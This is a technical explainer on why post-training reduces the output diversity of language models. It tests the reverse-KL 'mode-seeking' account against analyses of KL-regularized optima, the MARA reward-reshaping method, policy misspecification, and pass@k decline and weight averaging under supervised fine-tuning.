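# Where divergence-based theories of collapse fail to match observed diversity loss

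## What does the mode-seeking account predict?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Drawing tokens from those probabilities one after another produces an answer, and repeating the process usually produces a different one. Developers first train the network on a very large body of text to get the base model, then use post-training to make it follow instructions and solve problems more reliably. Post-training also tends to make the model's answers to the same prompt more alike, and researchers call a large loss of this variety diversity collapse. The loss matters to anyone who samples many answers in the hope that one is right, and to anyone who wants varied stories or a range of opinions.

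The mode-seeking account is a common explanation of why post-trained models lose diversity. It attributes the loss to reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is usually part of the training objective in reinforcement learning for language models. Textbooks describe minimizing reverse KL as mode-seeking, meaning that the fitted distribution settles on one peak, or mode, of its target and leaves out the rest.

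### The stages of post-training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to assign higher likelihood to example answers from people or other models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. It widens the gap between their log-probabilities, each measured relative to a frozen model (the reference policy), and needs no separate reward model.

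In reinforcement learning, the model in training, called the policy, writes its own answers. A scoring rule gives each answer a number, the reward, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second network that developers train on human comparisons. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final number in a solution is correct. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a standard method for verifiable rewards, samples a group of answers to the same prompt. It calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are correct and receive a reward of 1 while the others receive 0, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about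 −0.6. The update raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative ones, with a clipping rule that limits the size of the step.

Suppose a prompt asks for the first line of a story set in a lighthouse. Four samples from a base model might include a smuggler's confession, an inventory of lamp oil, a child's letter to the keeper, and a paragraph from a travel guide. Four samples from a collapsed model might all describe, in different words, an old keeper climbing the stairs as a storm comes in. Losing the travel guide paragraph is an improvement because it doesn't answer the prompt, but losing the other three openings is not.

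*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured the effect on Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage. Across 15 tasks, sixteen answers from the 7-billion-parameter base model amounted to about 3.4 effectively distinct ones, compared with about 1.8 for the finished models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the figure for the finished models was 1.3.

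### Entropy and the two directions of KL

Entropy expresses how spread out a distribution is. For a policy π over possible answers y, it is

H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y).

Four equally probable answers have an entropy of ln 4, about 1.39, and the exponential of that is 4. If one answer has probability 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17 and its exponential is about 1.2, so the policy has little more than one answer in practice, although all four remain possible.

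The KL divergence compares two distributions:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)].

The KL divergence KL(P ‖ Q) is zero when P and Q are equal and positive otherwise. The order matters because the average is over P only. With p for the target and π for the trained policy, forward KL is KL(p ‖ π), an average over the target's samples, and reverse KL is KL(π ‖ p), an average over the policy's samples. Forward KL becomes very large where the target has probability and the policy has almost none. Reverse KL becomes very large where the policy often produces answers that the target almost never does. An answer that the policy never produces adds nothing to reverse KL, however common it is under the target.

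Textbooks such as *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) illustrate the difference by fitting one bell curve, a Gaussian, to a target that mixes several. Take a target with two equal peaks, one at −3 and one at +3, each a bell curve with standard deviation 1. Two candidate fits then score as follows, in natural logarithms:

| Candidate | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
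| Wide bell across both peaks (mean 0, standard deviation 3.2) | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Narrow bell on one peak (mean 3, standard deviation 1) | 8.3 | 0.69 |

The wide bell has a much lower forward KL than the narrow one, although it peaks at zero, where the target has almost no mass. The narrow bell has the lower reverse KL, although it leaves half the target uncovered, because ignoring an equal second peak adds only log 2, about 0.69. This is why forward KL is usually called mode-covering (or mass-covering) and reverse KL is called mode-seeking.

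Both outcomes depend on restricting the fit to a single bell curve, which cannot match a target with two peaks. *The Gaussian Neural Process* (2021) makes the general point that a KL divergence reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, and that even the best Gaussian approximation may not reach zero. If the fit can be a mixture of two bell curves, the trade-off disappears, because forward and reverse KL then have the same minimum at the target, which includes both peaks.

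A language model is not a bell curve. It turns a list of numbers called logits, one for each token in its vocabulary, into probabilities through a function called the softmax, which can represent as many peaks as there are tokens. Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, worked out what follows for distillation, the training of a small student model to imitate a larger teacher. Write p for the teacher's token probabilities and q for the student's. The derivative of forward KL with respect to the student's logit for token j is

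q(j) − p(j),

and the derivative of reverse KL is

q(j) [log(q(j)/p(j)) − KL(q ‖ p)].

The forward expression is zero for every token only if q equals p. The reverse expression is zero for every token only if q(j)/p(j) is the same for all tokens, and that ratio must be 1 because both sets of probabilities sum to one. In toy runs from a common starting point, both directions reached the target within 200 passes, whatever its shape.

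The proof assumes that each logit can change independently. A real network computes all of its logits from shared parameters, and developers stop training well short of convergence. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) argues that, for these reasons, the equivalence rarely holds in practice, particularly when the student is much smaller than the teacher. The objection is fair, but it means that for language models the two-peaked example only supports a claim about networks that are too small for their targets, or about training that ends early. That is much weaker than a claim about reverse KL itself. Also, neither direction of KL can add a second peak to a target that has only one.

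### Where each direction enters the objective

SFT maximizes the likelihood of example answers. If q is the distribution those examples come from, the average loss splits into two parts:

average of −log π(y) over q = H(q) + KL(q ‖ π).

The entropy of the data does not depend on the model, so lowering the loss means lowering forward KL. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) states this as a formal proposition. Forward KL encourages the model to cover the training examples, but it does not protect answers that the base model could produce and that are missing from those examples.

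Standard RLHF maximizes a different quantity:

average reward − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the reference policy and beta (β) is the weight of the penalty. A smaller beta permits more departure from the reference. Developers add the penalty because reward alone is a poor guide. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that with no penalty, a policy that puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer is already optimal. Not every recipe keeps the penalty, and the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 has none.

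The penalty alone is an odd culprit for collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the identity

−KL(π ‖ π₀) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log π₀(y),

so the penalty contains a bonus for entropy, together with a term that favors answers the reference policy finds probable. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly locates the pressure in the maximization of expected reward, with the KL term as a counterweight.

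The argument involves two reverse KL divergences. One is the penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference distribution. Defenders of the mode-seeking account usually mean the other, which is between the policy and the reference distribution reweighted toward high reward. The reward and the penalty together amount to this second divergence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes SFT as minimizing forward KL and reinforcement learning as minimizing reverse KL. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) classifies DPO, like RLHF, as minimizing reverse KL.

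The idea dates back to at least 2023. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a work on AI safety, traced the narrowness of RLHF models to a loss that resembles KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one used in pretraining, and suggested that the narrowness might be welcome. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) called the move from supervised training to reinforcement learning with reverse KL one plausible explanation of collapse.

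*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls reverse KL the root cause. Its derivation starts from reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus of weight α, where maximizing reward plus the bonus is the same as minimizing reverse KL to a target in which each answer's probability is proportional to exp(reward/α). GRPO has no entropy bonus, which corresponds to letting α shrink to zero, and Li and colleagues conclude that it is also mode-seeking and locks onto the first good solution it finds. They argue that the penalty toward the reference policy limits drift but does not stop the policy from collapsing onto one solution within the high-reward region. Forward KL to the reward-weighted target would be the ideal remedy if sampling from that target did not take so much computation.

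One step in this derivation is shaky, because as α shrinks to zero, the target itself shrinks to the highest-scoring answer, and forward KL to that target would leave the policy just as narrow. The direction of KL can matter only if several answers tie for the top reward, and even then the argument needs a reason why training drops some of them. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) dispute the account more broadly in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They argue that the common intuition about mode-seeking and mass-covering does not necessarily carry over to KL-regularized reinforcement learning, where coverage depends mainly on other factors, including the strength of the penalty.

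### How researchers measure diversity

No single number captures variety, and the usual measures can move in opposite directions on the same answers.

Distinct n-grams measure lexical diversity, the variety of wording, by counting how many different runs of n consecutive tokens appear in a set of answers. Long texts repeat themselves more, so Karouzos and colleagues divide the count by the number expected from random draws. The measure can still count paraphrases as diverse when they share the same meaning. On creative writing prompts, their adjusted score rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for one of the finished Olmo models, while the stories became much more alike in meaning.

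Embedding distance is meant to measure that likeness. A separate network converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The measure is the average distance over all pairs of answers, and it is near 0 when they mean the same thing. On the creative writing prompts, it fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The measure depends on which texts the embedding network places close together, and it can miss logical differences. When Karouzos and colleagues scored pairs of answers with an existing classifier that detects whether two texts contradict or imply each other, the stories still came out as logically distinct. The average also doesn't show how the answers are grouped, so ten answers in two tight clusters can score the same as ten scattered ones.

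The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of distinct answers. The calculation puts the pairwise similarities of K answers in a table, divides the table by K, and takes the exponential of the entropy of its eigenvalues. Sixteen copies of one answer score 1, eight copies each of two completely unrelated answers score 2, and sixteen completely unrelated answers score 16. The score misses any differences between answers that the embedding doesn't capture. Like embedding distance, it also counts varied wrong answers as diversity. Among correct answers only, the Olmo base model had about 1.7 effective answers and the finished models had 1.3 to 1.6, a much smaller gap than among all answers.

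Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts has a pass@16 of about 56%. Pass@k measures whether variety is useful, but it needs a checkable answer and doesn't show whether the correct samples share one method or use ten. It also saturates. On GSM8K, all the Olmo models reached a pass@16 of 94 to 97%, although the base model was right on 56% of single attempts and the finished reasoning model on 93%.

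### Four predictions

The mode-seeking account combines three claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true: that the objective's optimum is narrow, that training reaches this optimum, and that a different divergence would restore diversity. Four predictions test these claims.

The mode-seeking account predicts that collapse occurs only when training includes a reverse-KL term. The narrower version blames the penalty toward the reference policy, so reinforcement learning without that penalty should preserve diversity. Li and colleagues' broader version counts any reward maximization as reverse KL, so a run without the penalty is a weak test of it. Neither version counts SFT as reverse KL, so a large loss of diversity under SFT would count against both.

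The mode-seeking account predicts that switching from reverse to forward KL will restore diversity. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) explains that a forward-KL penalty averages over the reference policy's samples, so it penalizes the trained policy for every kind of solution it drops. A fair test changes the KL direction and keeps the data, the reward and the rest of the training recipe fixed. Even a positive result would need careful interpretation because, as GX-Chen and colleagues note, switching penalties also changes which policy is optimal.

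If collapse depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference in reverse KL, then diversity loss should be small when the measured KL is small and grow as it increases. The prediction fails if answers converge in meaning while the reported KL barely changes.

Under the mode-seeking account, trained policies should match the optimum of the KL-regularized objective. The reference policy, the reward and beta determine how diverse that optimum is, and researchers can calculate its diversity in small enough problems. If a trained policy is much less diverse than the optimum, something in the training process that the objective does not describe has reduced its diversity, and if it is much more diverse, it has not reached the optimum.

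## How narrow is the policy that the KL-regularized objective asks for?

The mode-seeking account begins with the claim that the objective's optimum is narrow. The optimum has an exact formula, which gives each answer's probability after perfect training in terms of the reference policy, the reward and beta. Depending largely on the rewards, the optimum may put almost all its probability on one answer or keep all the variety that the reference policy has among correct answers.

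### The optimum under a reverse-KL penalty

For a single prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)],

where R(y) is the reward for answer y. Now define a distribution G by multiplying each reference probability by exp(R(y)/β) and dividing by the total, Z, so that the results sum to one:

G(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

Solving this for the reward gives R(y) = β log G(y) − β log π₀(y) + β log Z. Putting that into the objective cancels the terms in π₀ and leaves

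J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ G).

Z does not depend on the policy, so the objective is highest when KL(π ‖ G) is zero, which happens when the policy equals G. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* points out that this equivalence needs the KL penalty, so it does not cover verifiable-reward runs that omit the penalty.

The ratio of two answers' probabilities is simpler still, because Z cancels:

G(y₁) / G(y₂) = [π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂)] × exp([R(y₁) − R(y₂)] / β).

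If two answers are equally probable under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1, the objective's optimal policy at β = 0.1 makes the better answer e¹, or about 2.7, times as probable as the other. At β = 0.01 the ratio is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, it is more than 10⁴³.

In the lighthouse example, suppose the smuggler's confession, the inventory of lamp oil and the child's letter start out equally probable, and a reward model scores them 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. The optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. At β = 0.01, the confession gets more than 99.99%, although all three scored highly. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus has the same effect.

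*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It argues that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse because the optimum gives some probability to every answer that the reference policy could produce. The premise is correct, but an answer with a probability of one in 22,000 is very unlikely to appear in sixteen samples.

### Equal rewards for correct answers

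A verifiable reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, A with a reference probability of 0.4 and B with 0.1, and one wrong answer with 0.5. The exponential factor is the same for A and B, so A stays four times as probable as B at every value of β. Only the wrong answer loses probability, falling to 0.27 at β = 1 and 0.00005 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, A has a probability of 0.8 and B has 0.2.

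The effective number of answers, measured as the exponential of entropy, is 2.6 under the reference policy and 1.6 under this optimum. Among correct answers alone, it is 1.6 under both, so the whole loss comes from removing errors. The chance that ten samples include B at least once rises from 65% under the reference policy to 89% under the optimum.

GX-Chen and colleagues stress a drawback of this result. If A and B earn equal reward and the reference policy makes A a thousand times as likely as B, then the optimum does too, and lowering beta will not change that. They call an optimum multimodal only if all high-reward answers have high probability, and by that standard a lopsided reference policy guarantees a collapsed optimum. Collapse can also mean a loss of variety relative to the base model. With equal rewards, the objective adds no such loss, because the optimum is exactly as narrow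 among correct answers as the reference policy. In RLHF, the reference policy has usually already gone through SFT, so the optimum also lacks any variety that SFT removed.

### The optimum under a forward-KL penalty

With a forward-KL penalty, the objective becomes

average reward − β KL(π₀ ‖ π).

Apart from a constant, this equals Σ π(y) R(y) + β Σ π₀(y) log π(y). To maximize it while the probabilities sum to one, set the derivative with respect to each π(y) equal to a shared constant λ (a Lagrange multiplier):

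R(y) + β π₀(y) / π(y) = λ.

Rearranging gives the optimum:

π(y) = β π₀(y) / (λ − R(y)).

The constant λ has to be larger than the highest reward, and only one value makes the probabilities sum to one. If A and B have the same reward, they have the same denominator, and their ratio is again 4:1. The two optima for the example are as follows, with the probabilities in the order A, B, wrong answer:

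| β | Reverse-KL penalty | Forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.585, 0.146, 0.269 | 0.566, 0.141, 0.293 |
| 0.1 | 0.800, 0.200, 0.00005 | 0.762, 0.190, 0.048 |
| 0.01 | 0.800, 0.200, 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.796, 0.199, 0.005 |

The forward-KL penalty keeps more variety here only in the sense that it keeps more of the wrong answer.

The direction of the KL penalty has a larger effect when rewards differ by degrees. Suppose two answers are equally probable under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1. Under the forward-KL optimum, the higher-reward answer is 2.4 times as probable as the other at β = 0.1 and 20 times as probable at β = 0.01. Under reverse KL at β = 0.01, the ratio is 22,000. At a ratio of 20, the lower-reward answer still makes up about one sample in 21, so repeated sampling can find it. But the same β does not constrain the policy equally under the two penalties.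 Reverse KL with β = 0.033 also gives a ratio of about 20, so in this two-answer case a developer using reverse KL at β = 0.01 could get the same policy by switching to forward KL or by raising β.

The forward-KL optimum matters somewhat in practice even for developers who never chose it, because the KL estimator in GRPO has the gradient of a forward-KL penalty (Zhang and Ba, 2026, *EMA Policy Gradient*).

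### A penalty is not a target

A forward-KL penalty compares the policy with the reference policy, and the reward enters the objective as a separate term. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that optimizing the two terms together is not equivalent to minimizing forward KL to any fixed target distribution, except in trivial cases such as a reward that is the same for every answer. For the gradients to match, the target would have to contain the product of the reward and the policy's current probability, so it would change whenever the policy changed. The textbook intuition that minimizing forward KL makes a policy cover its target therefore does not carry over to a forward-KL penalty.

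Minimizing forward KL to G amounts to SFT on answers sampled from G. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that some existing methods approximate this by generating many answers, keeping those with high rewards and fine-tuning on them. If the policy can match G exactly, minimizing forward KL to G ends at the same G as ordinary RLHF, however narrow G is. It changes only how training approaches the optimum, whereas a forward-KL penalty changes the optimum itself.

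### Strength, reward scale and the reference policy

GX-Chen and colleagues name the strength of the penalty, the reward scale, and the reference probabilities as the main influences on coverage. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the reverse-KL optimum as dividing beta by ten, so a value of beta means little without the reward scale.

The three quantities meet in a break-even value of beta, at which a common answer and a rarer but better one are equally probable:

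β = [R(rare) − R(common)] / log [π₀(common) / π₀(rare)].

If a grader gives A 0.9 and B 1.0, the break-even value of β is 0.1 / ln 4, or about 0.072. A is more probable than B only when β is above that value. At β = 0.01, B is about 5,500 times as probable as A. GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula in a simulation with 100 possible outputs and two high-reward regions, with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0. According to the formula, the more probable region should switch at β of about 0.13, and in the trained policy it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

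Only a limited range of beta keeps both answers common, and that range shifts when the rewards or the reference probabilities change. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* similarly argues that the penalty prevents collapse only with careful tuning. A real training run usually applies a single beta to thousands of prompts, each with its own break-even values.

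The formulas support this argument most strongly when correct answers have equal rewards, because the direction of the penalty then doesn't affect their relative probabilities. With graded rewards, the direction does change the shape of the optimum. In the conference version of the work, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) list the type of regularizer among the factors that jointly define the target, along with its strength, the reward and the reference model. They still find that both directions tend to concentrate the optimum on a single high-reward region under common settings.

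### Changing the reward instead

If the optimum is the problem, developers can choose a different one. The method that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), uses the break-even condition to make all good answers equally probable. For each batch of samples, the algorithm takes the answers whose reward is at or above a threshold and picks as its anchor, z, the one that the reference policy finds most probable. It then replaces the reward of every answer y in that set with

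R(z) + β [log π₀(z) − log π₀(y)].

In the running example, the anchor is A. B's reward rises from 1 to 1 + β ln 4, which is 1.14 at β = 0.1, and this increase exactly offsets B's lower reference probability. At the new optimum, A and B each have a probability of about 0.5, and the wrong answer is as rare as before. The method doesn't need a separate measure of how different two answers are. Its drawback is that the optimum is uniform over individual texts that pass the threshold, not over ideas. An idea with a thousand acceptable phrasings gets a thousand times the probability of an idea with one, and clumsy text that passes the threshold becomes as probable as fluent text.

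In the clearest test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-3B on a prompt that asks for a random integer, either 1 or 2. The reward was 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. Across a range of betas and random seeds, all but one of the runs with ordinary KL regularization ended up producing a single number. With MARA, many runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often and still learned the format.

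The failures in this experiment do not fit the formula well. Both numbers earned the same reward, so the optimal policy keeps the original model's ratio between them. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the original model preferred, but some ended with only 2s. No value of beta makes that reversal optimal, so at least some of the collapse came from the training process.

A second test used open-ended requests from real chat users. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B against a reward model and sampled ten answers to each prompt in a separate set. They compared MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, a related method that measures each answer's reward against the average for the other answers in its group.

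| Model | Held-out reward | Distinct n-grams (adjusted) | Embedding distance | Distinct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA had the best held-out rewards and the most varied wording, but it did not raise semantic diversity as measured by embedding distance. The last column is an estimate of how many of the ten answers are functionally different, with standard errors around 0.25. The gain for the reverse-KL version is therefore within the noise, and the gain for the forward-KL version is about twice the uncertainty in the difference. GRPO and RLOO also lost hardly any distinct answers, so there was little collapse to fix.

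The third test was in drug discovery, where a model generates molecules as strings of characters and the reward combines predicted binding strength with ease of synthesis. Within a budget of 10,000 reward evaluations, MARA found 4 to 12% more unique high-reward molecules than REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method, in four comparisons, and two of those gains were statistically significant. On a broader measure, the number of structurally separate groups of molecules, MARA was mostly level with REINVENT and in one comparison significantly worse, finding 59 groups to REINVENT's 67.

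### When the policy cannot match the optimum

The results so far assume that the policy can represent any distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) starts from the same optimum but drops this assumption, and its conclusion is more favorable to the mode-seeking account.

With rewards of 0 and 1 and no penalty, a policy that always gives A scores the same as one that always gives B or any mixture of the two. Any positive beta breaks the tie. As beta shrinks, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference policy with the wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. In the running example, this model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. The share of correct answers at the optimum is never lower than under the reference policy, so pass@k cannot fall either. The exact optimum therefore cannot explain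 why some models trained with verifiable rewards have a lower pass@k than their base model at large k.

The optimum comes close to the filtered model even when β is not tiny. If the reference policy is right 10% of the time, the optimum is right 90% of the time at β = 0.23 and more than 99.9% of the time at β = 0.1. Lowering β further should then change almost nothing, but it can make a large difference if no setting of the policy's parameters reproduces the filtered model (misspecification).

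Dymetman compares two attainable policies. Each policy's score is its share of correct answers minus beta times its reverse KL from the reference policy. As beta shrinks, even a slight advantage in correctness outweighs a large loss of variety. A model that writes one token at a time can easily memorize one correct answer, because it only has to favor the right next token at each step. To reproduce the filtered model, it has to get the proportions right wherever correct answers branch, and for some verifiers no standard model of this kind can do so. Dymetman therefore expects the pressure for correctness to push training toward a few memorized answers, but presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee.

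Dymetman illustrates the mechanism with a toy experiment that has 27 possible answers, each a sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. An answer is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine sequences are correct, and the base model produces one of them about 35% of the time. The trained policy is a bigram model, which chooses each token by looking only at the one before it, so its last token cannot depend directly on its first. Dymetman computed every gradient exactly and trained the policy from the base model at different values of beta. At β = 0.2, the three sequences that repeat a single token together had 97% of the probability, and at β = 0.1, one sequence had 97%. The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0, equivalent to about seven equally probable answers, while the trained policy's entropy fell to 0.04.

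Dymetman attributes the collapse to reverse KL and favors objectives, such as forward KL, that target the filtered model directly. Reverse KL to the filtered model is infinite for any policy that gives wrong answers some probability, as language models always do, whereas forward KL is finite. In the toy experiment, the bigram policy with the lowest forward KL to the filtered model stayed much closer to that model. But like the wide bell curve, it put probability where its target has little or none, and it was correct only 39% of the time.

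GX-Chen and colleagues assume that the policy can match its target and that training achieves this match, so forward and reverse KL to the same target lead to the same policy. Dymetman assumes that the policy cannot match the target, so the direction of KL determines which properties of the target are lost. As an alternative to ordinary RLHF, GX-Chen and colleagues analyze a forward-KL penalty toward the reference policy, whereas Dymetman proposes forward KL to the filtered model. The two analyses are therefore compatible. Which one better describes a large language model depends on how closely the model can approximate its own filtered version. Dymetman notes that the link between this approximation gap and the model's architecture is largely unexplored.

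Misspecification also explains only part of the collapse in the toy experiment. A bigram policy that is always correct can produce at most three sequences, because the middle token has to determine both of its neighbors. But it can spread its probability over the three repeated-token sequences in the base model's proportions. This policy has a lower reverse KL from the base model than a policy that produces only one of the three, and both are always correct, so it scores higher at every positive beta. The restriction to bigrams therefore accounts for the fall from nine correct sequences to three, and the path of gradient ascent accounts for the further fall to one. Dymetman found a similar problem with a policy flexible enough to represent the filtered model. Training from the base model at a small beta still led to collapse, but starting from a policy already trained at a moderate beta greatly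 reduced it, even though the objective and optimum were the same.

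## Why does supervised fine-tuning reduce diversity without a reverse-KL objective?

SFT has no reward and no penalty for diverging from a reference policy, so it directly tests the prediction that diversity collapses only when training includes a reverse-KL term. If models still lose much of their diversity during SFT, reverse KL is not necessary for collapse.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) found that RLHF reduced output diversity relative to SFT. Because that comparison starts from the SFT model, it doesn't measure how much diversity SFT had already removed. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 workshop paper by O'Mahony and colleagues, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, as evidence that SFT reduces diversity by itself.

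### One demonstration per prompt

The forward KL in SFT penalizes low probability only on answers that appear in the training data, and many datasets have only one demonstration per prompt. For such a prompt, the target distribution puts all its probability on a single answer y*, so the loss is −log π(y*), which reaches zero only when the model gives y* a probability of 1. Reverse KL to the same target would have the same optimum.

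Suppose a base model gives ten answers to a prompt, each with a probability of 10%, and SFT trains it on the first. The derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is the answer's current probability, minus 1 if the answer is the demonstration. With a step size of 1, the first update therefore raises the demonstration's logit by 0.9 and lowers each of the others by 0.1. Repeating the update gives these results:

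| Passes over the example | Demonstrated answer | Each other answer | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| 1 | 23% | 8.5% | 9.3 |
| 3 | 58% | 4.7% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 76% | 2.7% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 89% | 1.2% | 1.8 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.1% | 1.1 |

Over ten passes, the forward KL from the training data to the model falls from 2.30 to 0.12, while the forward KL from the base model to the trained model rises from 0 to 1.68. The trained model therefore covers the training data well but no longer covers many of the base model's answers well. The update also doesn't depend on answer quality, so a good alternative answer and a nonsensical one lose probability at the same rate if they start out equally likely.

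The example exaggerates what a single pass does to a real model. Suppose a dataset has thousands of story prompts, each with one opening, and the openings fall equally into ten kinds. On a new prompt, the model minimizes its expected loss by giving each kind a probability of 10%, so one demonstration per prompt can still teach variety. Repeated passes can reduce that variety, because a large network can memorize which opening belongs to which prompt, and the training loss keeps falling as the network becomes more certain.

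In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) demonstrate the effect of this growing certainty with a linear classifier that sorts points in 1,000 dimensions into two groups. Once the classifier had separated the training points, further training only made its weights larger. On 400 new points, the probability it assigned to the correct group moved toward 0 or 1. The average probability of a correct guess kept rising, but the chance of at least one correct guess in several tries fell.

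Narrowing on some prompts can also spread to others, because the same parameters produce all the answers. The clearest measurement comes from reinforcement learning. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) counted the distinct final answers that two models gave to mathematics questions during training. Questions that a model had never answered correctly provided no reward signal, yet the models in training still tried fewer distinct answers to them than their starting models did with the same number of samples. Song and colleagues attribute this to narrowing on the questions that the models had already solved. SFT also updates one set of parameters for every prompt, so the same spread is plausible there, although this experiment did not test it.

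### Accuracy rises while pass@k falls

Dang and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Each run made up to ten passes over 30,000 rephrased training problems from either GSM8K or the harder MATH dataset. They then sampled 100 solutions to every test problem at successive checkpoints. Pass@1 kept improving as training went on, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier and then declined.

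This pattern predates the current interest in reasoning models. Dang and colleagues note that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues saw pass@1 rise and pass@k fall in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the 2021 paper that introduced GSM8K.

Average pass@k can fall while average pass@1 rises only if the model gets worse at some problems. This is because a model that solves a problem with probability ρ on each attempt has a pass@k of 1 − (1 − ρ)^k on that problem, which rises whenever ρ rises. For example, if a model solves each of two problems half the time, its average pass@1 is 50% and its average pass@4 is 94%. If more training raises its success rate to 100% on one problem and lowers it to 10% on the other, average pass@1 rises to 55% and average pass@4 falls to 67%.

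Dang and colleagues express this as an upper bound:

average pass@k ≤ 1 − [(average error)² + variance of ρ]^(k/2).

SFT lowered the average error but raised the variance. On the GSM8K test problems, Gemma's success rates moved toward 0% and 100%, as they would if the model repeated a single answer to each problem and that answer was sometimes wrong. Pass@k also fell. Removing wrong answers alone could not cause that, so SFT took probability away from correct answers on at least some problems.

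Three direct measures of variety also declined as Gemma's training continued: the share of distinct final answers, the share of distinct sequences of arithmetic operations, and the distance between embeddings of the solutions. The second measure can distinguish between methods that lead to the same answer.

The decline in pass@k can be modest when developers tune the sampling temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads its choices among tokens. In one comparison, pass@8 was 76.0% at the best checkpoint and 73.7% at the last. This difference is uncertain because Dang and colleagues report the same best-checkpoint figures for Qwen in one table and Gemma in another. The comparison also includes an ideal procedure that submits the model's most probable distinct answers instead of sampling with repeats. With eight answers, it would have found the correct one on 90% of problems at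 the best checkpoint and 88% at the last. Many correct answers therefore remained fairly high in the model's ranking, but ordinary sampling kept producing the most probable answer.

A broader dataset produced a weaker effect. Dang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already post-trained model, for five passes over OpenThoughts-114k. This dataset contains mathematics, science and coding questions with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the share of distinct answers fell. Pass@16 and pass@32 improved more slowly than before but did not drop. Minimizing the SFT loss therefore does not always cause collapse, at least over a training run of this length.

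### What the remedies reveal

Dang and colleagues recovered most of the lost pass@k without more training. They averaged the weights of two checkpoints from the same run:

w = ½ w(early) + ½ w(late),

where the early checkpoint came from the end of the first pass over the data. The method is a variant of WiSE-FT, an existing technique that averages a fine-tuned model's weights with its pretrained weights to make it more robust. On GSM8K, both pass@1 and pass@k of the averaged model kept rising as the late checkpoint received more training. On MATH500, a test set of 500 problems from MATH, the averaged Gemma model did 5 to 7% better than the final checkpoint when a voting rule or a separate scoring model chose among many samples.

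Simpler ways of restoring variety had drawbacks. Stopping training early kept pass@k high but reduced single-attempt accuracy somewhat. Raising the temperature also increased pass@k, but it made errors more likely and never raised pass@k to the level of the final averaged model.

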